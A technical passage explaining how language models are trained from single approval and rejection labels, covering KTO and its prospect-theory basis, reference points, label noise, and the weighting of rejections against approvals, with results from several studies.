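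A better argument for using rejections is that they can be more reliable than approvals. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies checks that can prove an answer wrong but can't prove it right. A program that fails a valid test has a bug, but on three coding benchmarks, 20% to 67% of the programs that passed the public tests were still wrong. When a language model checked its own mathematics, at least 96% of its rejections were correct, while about 45% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

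Xu and colleagues therefore trained only on the rejections and treated accepted answers as unlabelled. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B's Pass@16 was 46.9 before training, 48.9 after GRPO training on both acceptances and rejections, and 52.9 with their method. The method still uses acceptances to weight the rejections, giving each rejection more weight when more of the other answers to the same prompt were accepted. It ignores prompts where every answer was rejected, because those rejections don't show which answers should become more likely.

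Human rejections may sometimes be more reliable than human approvals. A reader who spots a false date has good grounds for a thumbs down, while a reader who finds nothing wrong may have missed an error. But people also reject accurate answers that they didn't want to hear, so either label could be the more reliable one. A developer could find out which by having experts recheck a sample of each.

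## Judging an output against a reference point

A thumbs up marks an output as good but doesn't show how it compares with others the model could have written. Suppose a user approves an answer whose log-ratio against the reference model is now 15. If the policy's outputs have an average log-ratio of 2, training has clearly favoured the approved answer. If the average is also 15, the answer has gained no more than a typical output.

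A *reference point* is the level above which an output counts as a gain and below which it counts as a loss. DPO takes this level from the rejected output in each pair, and GRPO takes it from the average reward for the same prompt. A single approval or rejection label comes with neither a paired output nor an average reward. The best-known method for supplying a substitute is Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues based on a psychological theory of gains and losses.

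### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed *prospect theory* to explain why people turn down gambles that would make them money on average. According to the theory, people judge an outcome by its distance from a reference point. An employee who expected a bonus of $500 and receives $300 may experience it as a loss of $200. The theory's value function is

$$v(d) = d^{\,\alpha} \ \text{ for a gain}, \qquad v(d) = -\lambda\,|d|^{\,\alpha} \ \text{ for a loss},$$

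where $d$ is the outcome minus the reference point $z_0$. The exponent $\alpha$ sets the curvature, and $\lambda$ sets how much more a loss counts than a gain of the same size, which is called *loss aversion*. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman offered people monetary gambles and asked what certain sum they would accept instead. The median values were 0.88 for $\alpha$ and 2.25 for $\lambda$.

With those values, a gain of $100 is worth 57.5 and a loss of $100 is worth −129.5. A gain of $200 is worth 105.9, which is less than twice the value of a $100 gain. The possible win on a coin toss would have to be about $251 to offset a possible loss of $100.

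The full theory also has a weighting function, which describes how people misjudge probabilities, for example by overestimating rare events. Ethayarajh and colleagues left it out because people don't see the full distribution of a language model's outputs.

### How KTO adapts the value function

KTO replaces each part of the formula with something a developer can compute during training:

1. The outcome is the output's log-ratio, written $r$, instead of a sum of money.
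2. The logistic function $\sigma$ replaces the power of 0.88, which makes training numerically unstable. It is also S-shaped, so it flattens as gains or losses grow. A setting $\beta$ controls how quickly it flattens.
3. Two weights, $\lambda_D$ for desirable (approved) outputs and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable (rejected) ones, replace the single loss-aversion number.
4. The reference point $z_0$ is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. As an average log-ratio, it describes how far training has raised a typical output.

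The resulting loss for one labelled output is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\big] & \text{if approved} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\big] & \text{if rejected.} \end{cases}$$

The first policy for the Australia question had a KL divergence of 0.023 and log-ratios of 0.182 for "Canberra" and −0.288 for "Sydney". With $\beta$ at 0.1 and both weights at 1, an approval of "Canberra" has a loss of $1 - \sigma(0.1 \times 0.159)$, or 0.496. A rejection of "Sydney" has a loss of $1 - \sigma(0.1 \times 0.311)$, or 0.492. Both losses were 0.5 before training.

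For the bolder policy, which gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9, the rejection's loss falls to 0.439. The approval's loss is still 0.495 because the KL divergence has risen to 0.39 while the log-ratio of "Canberra" has risen to 0.588. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as an advantage. If training raises an approved output's probability bluntly, the reference point also rises and the loss doesn't improve, so the model has to learn what specifically made the output good.

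That explanation is doubtful, because KTO treats $z_0$ as a constant when it computes an update. An approval therefore always pushes the output's probability up, and a rejection always pushes it down, whichever side of the reference point the output is on. The reference point affects only how strong the push is. A policy that always answered "Canberra" would have an approval loss of 0.5, the same as before training, so the loss can be a poor guide to progress.

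The effect on strength is much larger for long answers, whose log-ratios can reach the tens. With the same settings, the losses and the strength of the push are:

| Log-ratio minus reference point | Loss if approved | Loss if rejected | Push, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 3% |
| −10 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 79% |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 100% |
| +10 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 79% |
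| +50 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 3% |

KTO thus learns most from outputs near the reference point. An approved output has almost no effect on training at +50, where the policy has already made it much more likely, or at −50, where the policy has made it much less likely. DPO gives little weight only to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin. When the gap between a pair's two log-ratios is 50 in the wrong direction, DPO gives the pair 99% of the maximum weight.

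### Estimating the reference point

Computing $z_0$ exactly would require sampling many new outputs from the policy during training, which is slow. KTO instead reuses the outputs in the current batch but matches them with the wrong prompts. The first prompt gets the second output, the second prompt gets the third, and so on, with the last prompt getting the first output. The estimate is the average log-ratio of these mismatched pairs, or zero if the average is negative:

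$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}\right).$$

A batch might therefore include the probability of a pasta recipe as an answer to the question about Australia. The correct pairs are less suitable because people or models often chose those outputs as clear examples of good or bad answers, which makes their log-ratios unusually high or low.

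The estimate is biased for several reasons. A true KL divergence is never negative, but replacing only the negative averages with zero pushes the estimate up. The outputs also don't come from the current policy and don't answer the prompts. Training may make rejected outputs less likely after any prompt, which pulls the estimate down. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that people's reference points are biased too, because people overweight outputs they have judged recently, but this doesn't imply that the two biases match.

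An error in $\hat z_0$ does limited damage because it can't reverse the direction of a push. If the true value is 5 and the estimate is 0, an output with a log-ratio of 15 gets 60% of the maximum push instead of 79%. If the model has already undergone supervised fine-tuning on the approved outputs, the estimate quickly approaches zero, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say developers can set it to zero to save computation.

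In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) adapted KTO to models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing from left to right. These models can only estimate the probability of an output, and doing so takes a lot of computation. The researchers therefore replaced the mismatched pairs with the average log-ratio of the correct pairs in the batch, which needs no further computation. They proved that no other single number for the whole batch leaves less estimation noise in the centred scores. An AI judge preferred the trained model to the original about 66% of the time on one dataset and 62% on another.

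*Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts via Multimodal RLHF Preference Alignment* (2026) also takes its reference point from a batch's log-ratios. Averaging the correct pairs has a drawback, because the average depends on the mix of labels. In a batch with nine approvals and one rejection, it will be close to the approved outputs' own log-ratios.

### The original experiments

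Ethayarajh and colleagues first tested KTO on preference pairs, treating each preferred output as approved and each dispreferred one as rejected. They trained Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on three datasets of human preferences. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the example answers used for supervised fine-tuning.

After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every model size. Without it, KTO did better on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. DPO without fine-tuning made answers much longer, and some models invented whole conversations. The two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models.

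A second set of experiments used Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4's labels from UltraFeedback. GSM8K contains mathematics word problems, BBH contains difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU contains multiple-choice knowledge questions.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 |
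| KTO, one output per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 58.5 |
| KTO, DPO's curve instead of an S-shape | 42.5 | 43.2 | 58.3 |
| KTO, straight line instead of an S-shape | 42.0 | 6.1 | 57.3 |
| KTO, approvals at half weight | 47.0 | 30.5 | 57.4 |

KTO scored 13.5 points higher than DPO on GSM8K after training on the same data. But on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, KTO scored 31.2 and DPO scored 36.5.

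Fixing the reference point at zero lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH, and barely changed MMLU. Replacing the S-shaped curve with the one DPO uses lowered the GSM8K and BBH scores by 11.0 and 9.4 points. This suggests that the reference point helps, but the shape of the loss matters more.

The runs with one output per prompt are closest to real approval and rejection labels. Keeping only one output removed half the data, and KTO still beat DPO on GSM8K and BBH, though it scored 0.2 points lower on MMLU. The researchers did the same with Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that people had written and ranked, which removed 72% of the training data. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to those in the dataset 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error were almost 4 points, so the difference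 between 63.1% and 60.0% could be chance.

Human judges saw a larger difference between the methods. In 214 comparisons for each model, they preferred the KTO model's answers to the dataset's 72.9% of the time, and they preferred the DPO model's answers to the dataset's 62.1% of the time. KTO also beat DPO on Llama-7B after the researchers discarded 90% of the approved outputs and gave the remaining ones more weight. No experiment in the paper used labels from people who had pressed a button under a single answer.

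### Later comparisons and uses

The models in those experiments are small and date from 2024 or earlier. Later comparisons are more mixed. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) trained Llama3-8B-Instruct with KTO and with DPO on outputs scored by a learned reward model. An AI judge compared the trained models' answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo. When the training outputs came from other models, the KTO model won 17.4% of its comparisons and the DPO model won 18.1%. When they came from the policy itself, the figures were 22.5% and 25.0%. Similar DPO runs had standard errors of about 1.3 points, so neither difference is conclusive, but KTO had no advantage. Training on the policy's own outputs made more difference than the choice between the two losses.

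Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested whether training on one kind of material carries over to another. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it on people's preferences between such summaries. An AI judge preferred the DPO model's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 89.9% of the time, and the KTO model's 81.1% of the time. For summaries of news articles, the figures were 58.1% and 51.1%.

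KTO did better than DPO on safety. The researchers trained OLMo-3-7B, without supervised fine-tuning first, on labels marking which of two answers about cybercrime was safer. They then tested it with prompts about violence. An automated moderation system passed 76.5% of the KTO model's answers and 58.1% of the DPO model's. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that KTO's use of separate labels may explain the result. The labels were relative, though, so some "approved" answers may have been unsafe, just less so than the alternative.

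Developers also use KTO where a program supplies the labels. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) used automatic tests to label each function in a program as well as the whole program. Each function had its own log-ratio and reference point, so training could favour the correct parts of a failed program. On a hard coding benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 11.5% higher, in relative terms, than one trained with ordinary KTO. Results got worse when a language model replaced the tests as the judge of each function, because it marked too many correct functions as wrong.

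### Mislabelled outputs and disagreement

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer two theoretical reasons why KTO could match DPO with less informative labels. One is that KTO almost ignores outputs far from the reference point. If an approved output still has a very low log-ratio after much training, the label may be a mistake, and a small update keeps the model from fitting it. But the output may also be a correct answer to a difficult question. KTO can't distinguish the two cases, so it risks *underfitting*, or failing to learn patterns in the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data to reduce that risk.

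There is also a more general reason to expect resistance to errors. If $u$ is the quantity inside the logistic function, the loss with a correct label is $\ell(u) = 1 - \sigma(u)$. With the wrong label it is $\ell(-u)$, and the two always add up to one. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are wrong and both weights are 1, the expected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(u) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-u) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(u).$$

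With 20% of the labels wrong, the expected loss is $0.2 + 0.6\,\ell(u)$, where $\ell(u)$ is the loss with correct labels. For a given reference point, the same policy minimises both. The errors weaken the training signal but don't change its direction. DPO's loss doesn't have this property, because a wrong label can add an unlimited amount to it.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, applied this result from classification theory to preference pairs. They replaced DPO's loss with the S-shaped one and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. With the original labels, the model trained with the S-shaped loss won 63.3% of comparisons judged by an AI, and the model trained with DPO won 60.3%. When 40% of the labels were reversed at random, the S-shaped loss gave a win rate of 60.7% and DPO gave 55.5%.

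The guarantee is weaker for approval and rejection labels. Raters may make one kind of error more often than the other. When raters compare two outputs, swapping the outputs turns one kind of error into the other, and Nishimori and colleagues use this to extend their proof to uneven errors. A single output can't be swapped, so if users reject accurate answers more often than they approve false ones, the errors no longer cancel out in the same way.

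The other theoretical reason concerns disagreement. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B and 40% prefer B. The policy that minimises DPO's loss satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the first factor is about 58. If the reference model gives B 100 times the probability of A, which can easily happen with long answers, the trained policy still produces B 1.7 times as often as A. With equal weights, the policy that minimises KTO's loss always produces A.

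That is an improvement if the 40% of raters in the minority made a mistake, because following the majority is then right. If they wanted something different, KTO discards their view completely, while DPO's result still depends on the size of the majority. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that letting the majority decide conflicts with many theories of fairness.

When thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels have equal weights, KTO raises the probability of an output that more than half of its raters approve and lowers it otherwise. It pushes an output with 95% approval up more strongly than one with 60%, but the loss has no finite stopping point for either. The weights set the cut-off of one half and the reference point doesn't affect it, so the reference point is not a standard of quality that an output has to meet.

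### Does the psychology matter?

Ethayarajh and colleagues also use prospect theory to explain why other methods work. They define a *human-aware loss* as one that compares an output's log-ratio with a reference point and applies a value function that never decreases and flattens as gains grow. They prove that DPO and the clipped loss used in PPO meet this definition.

In the researchers' experiments, DPO and a version of PPO matched or beat two methods outside the human-aware family at every model size. The difference was significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. Comparing two methods with two others can't show that human-awareness caused the difference, because the methods differ in many other ways, and the researchers say that the question is difficult to answer.

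The psychological premise has several weaknesses. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the value function to gambles for money, and Ethayarajh and colleagues write that people almost certainly judge text differently. Raters also never experience the quantity that KTO puts into the function. A user sees an answer about Canberra, but not how much more likely training has made it. A rater's reference point might be the quality of the answers they have come to expect, which $z_0$ does not measure.

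Loss aversion, the theory's best-known feature, is missing from KTO's default settings, which give approvals and rejections equal weight. Halving the weight of approvals makes a rejection count twice as much as an approval, close to the human figure of 2.25, but lowered the BBH score from 52.6 to 30.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend weights that give approvals at least as much total influence as rejections. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) also sets both weights to 1. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the weights and $\beta$ simply as settings to tune, which often takes substantial computation.

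KTO's resistance to errors comes from the flat ends of the logistic function, which Ethayarajh and colleagues adopted to make training numerically stable, and not from the human value function. With an exponent of 0.88, the human value function is nearly straight. Its slope falls by only 18% between a gain of 10 and a gain of 50, while KTO's push on the model falls from 79% of its maximum to 3%.

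KTO can be described without the psychology as a classifier that uses log-ratios as scores, with a loss that flattens at both ends and a moving centre. This description explains much of the evidence. The S-shape should help when labels contain errors, and it did in Nishimori and colleagues' experiments, which made no assumptions about how people value gains and losses. The description also explains why the straight-line version failed. A straight line meets the same condition for resisting label errors, since its losses for opposite labels also add up to a constant, but its gradient doesn't shrink as an output moves away from the reference point. The BBH score fell to 6.1 with that version, so the flattening must matter as well as the symmetry.

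Image models provide similar evidence. In *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion on about 238,000 approved and 691,000 rejected images, obtained by splitting up people's choices between two images. They tried loss-averse, risk-seeking and S-shaped curves, and the S-shaped curve worked best. They kept the idea of a reference point but wrote that it was unclear whether prospect theory's other assumptions about people applied. Their result fits prospect theory and the explanation from label errors equally well.

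Liu and colleagues added the probability weighting function that KTO had left out. They assumed that people misjudge the probabilities of text as they do those of monetary outcomes, but acknowledged that nothing guarantees this. Their method regularly replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and limits the range of each token's log-ratio. With data from other models, it raised KTO's win rate from 17.4% to 22.2%, about the same as KTO achieved with on-policy data.

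The same changes also helped GRPO on mathematics, where a checker rather than people scored the answers. With them, a small Qwen model reached 59.3% accuracy while sampling new solutions 1/64 as often as a standard run with the same accuracy. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception may still matter because the reasoning is in human language. A simpler explanation is possible for KTO. Most of the benefit came from updating the reference model, which keeps log-ratios small. KTO's loss is steepest when log-ratios are small, so each label has the most effect there.

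## How much a rejection should count against an approval

*Asymmetric weighting* means giving approvals and rejections different influence on the training update. A developer may want it because one kind of label is more common, one kind of mistake is more harmful, raters get one label wrong more often, or approvals and rejections change a model differently even when all else is equal. These reasons are easy to confuse because the developer responds to each by changing the same setting, but they can call for opposite adjustments.

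KTO has one weight for approvals, $\lambda_D$, and one for rejections, $\lambda_U$. Suppose many people have labelled the same output and a share $p$ of them approved it. Before weighting, an approval and a rejection of that output push equally hard in opposite directions. Training therefore favours the output only if $\lambda_D\, p$ is larger than $\lambda_U (1-p)$, which means

$$p > \frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_D + \lambda_U}.$$

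The weights determine what share of an answer's labels must be approvals before training makes the answer more likely. With equal weights, the cut-off is one half. If a rejection counts twice as much as an approval, the cut-off rises to two-thirds.

### Unequal numbers of labels

If a dataset has 100 approvals and 1,000 rejections and each label has the same weight, rejections have about ten times as much total influence. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend correcting for this by choosing weights that satisfy

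$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2},$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of approvals and rejections. With one approval for every 10 rejections and a rejection weight of 1, the approval weight should be between 10 and 15. When they discarded 90% of the approved outputs before training Llama-7B, they used 13.33. They found the range by experiment and didn't derive it from theory.

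At the lower end of the range, weight times count is the same for both labels and the cut-off equals the overall share of approvals in the data, so training favours outputs that are approved more often than average. With one approval per 10 rejections, the cut-off is 9%, so an answer that 12% of people approved and 88% rejected would still gain probability.

Whether it makes sense to give the rarer label extra weight depends on why the labels are unbalanced. In the Llama-7B experiment, the researchers had discarded approvals at random, so the extra weight made up for the missing ones. The same correction is reasonable if satisfied users give feedback less often than annoyed ones. But if most of the model's answers really are bad, the imbalance reflects their quality, and balancing the weights discards that information by turning absolute judgements back into comparisons with the average.

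GRPO makes a similar correction separately for each prompt. Suppose a checker gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each wrong one, and seven of eight sampled answers are correct. Subtracting the average reward of 0.875 gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.125 and the wrong one −0.875 (GRPO then rescales them all by the same factor). The totals for correct and wrong answers are equal in size, but the single rejection counts seven times as much as each approval. Equal weights in GRPO are therefore different from equal weights on raw labels.

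### Unequal costs of the two errors

Training can favour a bad output or suppress a good one. If the developer of a medical chatbot considers the first error nine times as bad as the second, rejections should have nine times the weight of approvals, so that training favours an output only when its approval rate is above 90%. No experiment can determine this ratio, because it depends on a decision about what the product is for.

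KTO's default weights for approvals and rejections are equal, and its recommended range leans towards approvals, although people sometimes describe it as punishing bad outputs more than it rewards good ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues think leaning towards approvals works because most benchmarks depend more on producing good outputs than on avoiding bad ones. A mathematics test, for example, gives no marks for either a blank or a wrong answer, so the model loses nothing by guessing. They suggest, but do not show, that giving rejections more total influence may work better for tasks such as preventing toxic language.

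KTO weights each output by its label, while prospect theory applies its loss-aversion coefficient to any outcome below the reference point. An approved output that training has made much less likely is a loss in KTO's terms, but it still gets the approval weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that later methods could give approvals a higher weight in such cases.

When one error is catastrophic, a developer may use only rejections. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a method in which a person watches an agent learn and blocks catastrophic actions. A classifier trained on the blocked actions can then do the blocking. The survey treats a block as strong negative feedback, but a block also prevents the action, which a rejection label can't do however large its weight. A developer who needs to guarantee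 that an action never happens therefore also needs a filter.

### Unequal reliability of the two labels

Suppose half of a model's outputs are good, and raters approve 90% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. Out of 100 outputs, they approve 45 good and 20 bad, and reject 5 good and 30 bad. An approval is then right 69% of the time and a rejection 86% of the time, which seems to justify giving rejections more weight. But these figures depend on the model as well as the raters:

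| Share of outputs that are good | Approvals that are right | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 86% |
| 62% | 79% | 79% |
| 80% | 90% | 60% |
| 90% | 95% | 40% |

The raters behave the same way in every row. As the model improves, they see fewer bad outputs and more good ones, so a larger share of their rejections are mistakes. A weight based on how often each label is right will therefore go out of date if training succeeds.

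#### Combining several labels

An older method shows how to measure the evidence in a label without this problem. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, studied agents that learn to play a game while a person marks some of their moves "right" or "wrong". Earlier methods had usually converted such marks into rewards. Griffith and colleagues instead treated each mark as evidence about whether the move was the right one. If a mark is correct with probability $C$, and $\Delta$ is the number of approvals minus the number of rejections, the probability that the move is right is

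$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

The formula follows from Bayes' rule, starting from even odds that the move is right. Each approval multiplies the odds by $C/(1-C)$, and each rejection divides them by the same number, so an approval and a rejection cancel out. If $C$ is 0.8, one approval makes the odds 4 to 1, or 80%, and a second makes them 16 to 1, or 94%. If $C$ is 0.5, the marks are no better than coin tosses and don't change the odds.

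Griffith and colleagues tested the method with a simulated teacher on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. When only 55% of the marks were correct, their Pac-Man agent scored almost the same as an agent that received no marks (a difference of 0.01, where 1 is the maximum possible reward). An agent that converted the marks into rewards scored 0.47 lower than the one without marks. The comparison favoured the new method because it was given the true value of $C$, while the other method kept settings tuned on perfect marks.

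In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues repeated the Pac-Man test with 26 people, who watched recorded games and pressed one key for a correct move and another for a bad one. The researchers set $C$ to 0.7 for both keys. On one board, an agent averaged 426 points without marks, 444 with marks from a simulated teacher and 462 with marks from people.

People did better because the simulated teacher judged moves by a single winning strategy and rejected moves that belonged to others. Its approvals were reliable but many of its rejections were wrong, and one value of $C$ can't represent that difference in reliability.

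#### When the error rates differ

The formula weights both labels equally because it assumes that raters recognise good and bad moves equally well. To drop that assumption, let $a$ be the probability that a rater approves a good output and $b$ the probability that a rater approves a bad one. By Bayes' rule, an approval multiplies the odds that the output is good by $a/b$, and a rejection multiplies them by $(1-a)/(1-b)$.

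For the lenient raters above, $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.4. An approval multiplies the odds by 2.25 and a rejection divides them by 6, so one rejection outweighs two approvals. Starting from even odds, an output with two approvals and one rejection has a 46% probability of being good. The original formula, with $C$ set to these raters' overall accuracy of 0.75, would have given 75%. For strict raters, who approve 60% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones, an approval multiplies the odds by 6 and a rejection divides them by 2.25.

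These multipliers stay the same as the model improves, as long as the raters' standards don't change. The share of good outputs affects only the starting odds. If 90% of outputs are good, the odds start at 9 to 1, and an approval from a lenient rater raises them to about 20 to 1, the 95% in the table. A developer can estimate $a$ and $b$ by having experts recheck a sample of labelled outputs.

However, the multipliers don't translate directly into weights for KTO. Bayes' rule combines several labels for one output, while a chatbot's answer usually has at most one. KTO needs a cut-off between the approval rates of bad and good outputs, here 40% and 90%, and equal weights already provide one. If raters approved 60% of bad outputs, equal weights would favour bad outputs too, and rejections would need more than 1.5 times the weight of approvals to prevent this.

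Balancing the numbers of approvals and rejections would also solve that problem, because the overall approval rate always lies between the approval rates for bad and good outputs. Lenient raters produce many approvals, so balancing already raises the relative weight of rejections. A developer who then raises it again because the raters are lenient corrects for leniency twice.

### Unequal effects on learning

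Approvals and rejections might need different weights even when they are equal in number, cost and reliability, because they change the model differently. The evidence comes from training the same model with several weightings and comparing the results.

In their Zephyr experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept the rejection weight at 1 and varied the approval weight. The experiments used equal numbers of approvals and rejections, based on GPT-4's labels.

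| Approval weight | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 57.4 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 58.3 | 30.3 |
| 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 58.5 | 32.8 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 58.1 | 32.1 |

Equal weights gave the best score on three of the four tests. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the best and worst scores in its column differ by about four problems. The table gives little support for favouring approvals. A weight of 1.33 is within the recommended range, but it scored 7.2 points lower on BBH than equal weights and 5.2 points lower than 0.75, which is outside the range. Doubling the approval weight lowered the GSM8K score more than halving it did, but lowered the BBH score less, so neither direction was consistently worse.

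#### Small weights on approvals

Zhu and colleagues, whose models learned mathematics well from wrong answers alone, also tried training on both correct and wrong answers, counting an approval a tenth as much as a rejection. A program checked the answers, and a correct one received a reward of +0.1 and a wrong one −1. They call the method Weighted-REINFORCE, after REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that multiplies each update by the reward.

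With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method scored 76.6 at Pass@1 and 96.7 at Pass@256 on the MATH test, both within a point of PPO and of training on wrong answers alone. On AIME 2025 it had the highest Pass@256, at 56.7, but only by one problem over training on wrong answers alone. On AMC23, its Pass@256 was 97.5, the same as PPO's and GRPO's and below the untrained model's 100.

The differences are small, and they don't isolate the effect of the weight. The published comparison includes PPO and GRPO, which calculate advantages differently, but it doesn't include the same algorithm with equal weights or with any weight between 0.1 and 1.

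In theory, the weight shouldn't matter here at all. If $P$ is the policy's probability of answering correctly and $w$ is the weight on approvals, the expected reward is

$$wP - (1-P) = (1+w)P - 1,$$

which is highest when $P$ is highest, whatever positive value $w$ has. Any benefit must come from the practical details of training, as it did when the models trained on only one kind of answer.

#### A sweep from 0.05 to 5

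In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of weights on medical questions, which have no single correct answer for a program to check. They trained Qwen3-8B, which wrote four answers to each question. Each answer received an automatic score that combined its format, its overlap with the wording of a reference answer, its similarity in meaning to that reference, and a language model's assessment of its reasoning. Answers at or above the average score for the question counted as approvals and the rest as rejections. No person labelled the answers during training.

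The researchers kept one weight at 1 and varied the other between 0.05 and 5. Some of the results on their two datasets, RJUA (urology) and CMD (general medicine), were:

| Approval weight | Rejection weight | RJUA wording | RJUA meaning | CMD wording | CMD meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.302 | 0.970 | 0.173 | 0.752 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.274 | 0.931 | 0.170 | 0.763 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.301 | 0.970 | 0.184 | 0.787 |
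| 1 | 5 | 0.335 | 0.976 | 0.187 | 0.793 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.337 | 0.983 | 0.186 | 0.754 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.322 | 0.958 | 0.185 | 0.808 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.263 | 0.903 | 0.194 | 0.778 |

On RJUA, the best results in both series came from weighting rejections five times as heavily as approvals. Zeng and colleagues conclude that this is roughly the right ratio for open-ended questions, but the CMD results don't support this. Two CMD runs with the same 1-to-5 ratio scored 0.793 and 0.754 for meaning, a gap about as large as any effect of changing the ratio. The best CMD scores for wording and meaning also came from different weights. Some of the variation may be noise, since the paper gives two wording scores for equal weights on RJUA, 0.301 and 0.312.

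The sweep also left out the language model's judgement of overall quality, which covered medical accuracy, completeness and safety. The researchers did report this judgement for models trained on one kind of answer. On CMD, models trained only on approvals scored 0.783 for quality, compared with 0.649 for those trained on both and 0.544 for those trained only on rejections. The ranking on wording was reversed. A sweep that used judged quality might therefore have favoured approvals.

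The effects on behaviour were more consistent. Larger rejection weights kept the policy's entropy high and made answers longer. With a rejection weight of 5, the model earned the highest reward but fluctuated late in training. Larger approval weights made answers shorter and lowered the entropy, almost to zero at a weight of 5.

Zeng and colleagues therefore proposed adjusting the approval weight during training. Their method, EAPO, starts the weight at 0.2 and multiplies it by the ratio of the policy's current entropy to its initial entropy, so the weight falls to 0.1 if the entropy halves. This kept entropy and answer length steady. EAPO improved quality only slightly, averaging 0.664 on RJUA, compared with 0.662 for training on rejections alone and 0.655 for equal weights. A fixed approval weight of 0.2 did better than EAPO on single answers, scoring 0.337 for wording and 0.983 for meaning,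 compared with EAPO's 0.330 and 0.973, so the main reason to adjust the weight is stability.

#### Weighting parts of an answer

A developer can also weight tokens differently within an answer, so that a rejection mainly affects the tokens that led to the error. In *GRAIL*, Pala, Toh and Poria (2026) estimate how sensitive the model's final answer is to each earlier token, and give more influential tokens a larger share of the update. The weights range from 0.5 to 5, and a typical token has a weight of 1. In their experiments, a program checked the model's answers to mathematics problems.

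In one experiment, the researchers applied these token weights only to correct answers, only to wrong ones, or to all of them. Every model still learned from both kinds of answer. Average accuracy on six tests was:

| Answers with token weights | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 55.2 | 57.7 |
| Correct answers | 53.3 | 58.2 |
| Wrong answers | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| All answers | 58.2 | 58.8 |

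The token weights helped most when they applied only to wrong answers. Pala and colleagues found that tokens in the middle of the reasoning had higher weights in wrong answers than in correct ones, and they suspect that these tokens mark where the reasoning failed. That is plausible, since a single faulty step can make a solution wrong.

Another possible cause is that the method gives the tokens of the final answer the maximum weight of 5, so applying it to wrong answers also multiplies the penalty on a wrong final answer by five. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the benefit of locating errors. Either way, the result isn't evidence for training on wrong answers alone or for giving every rejection a higher weight.

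#### Are praise and criticism mirror images?

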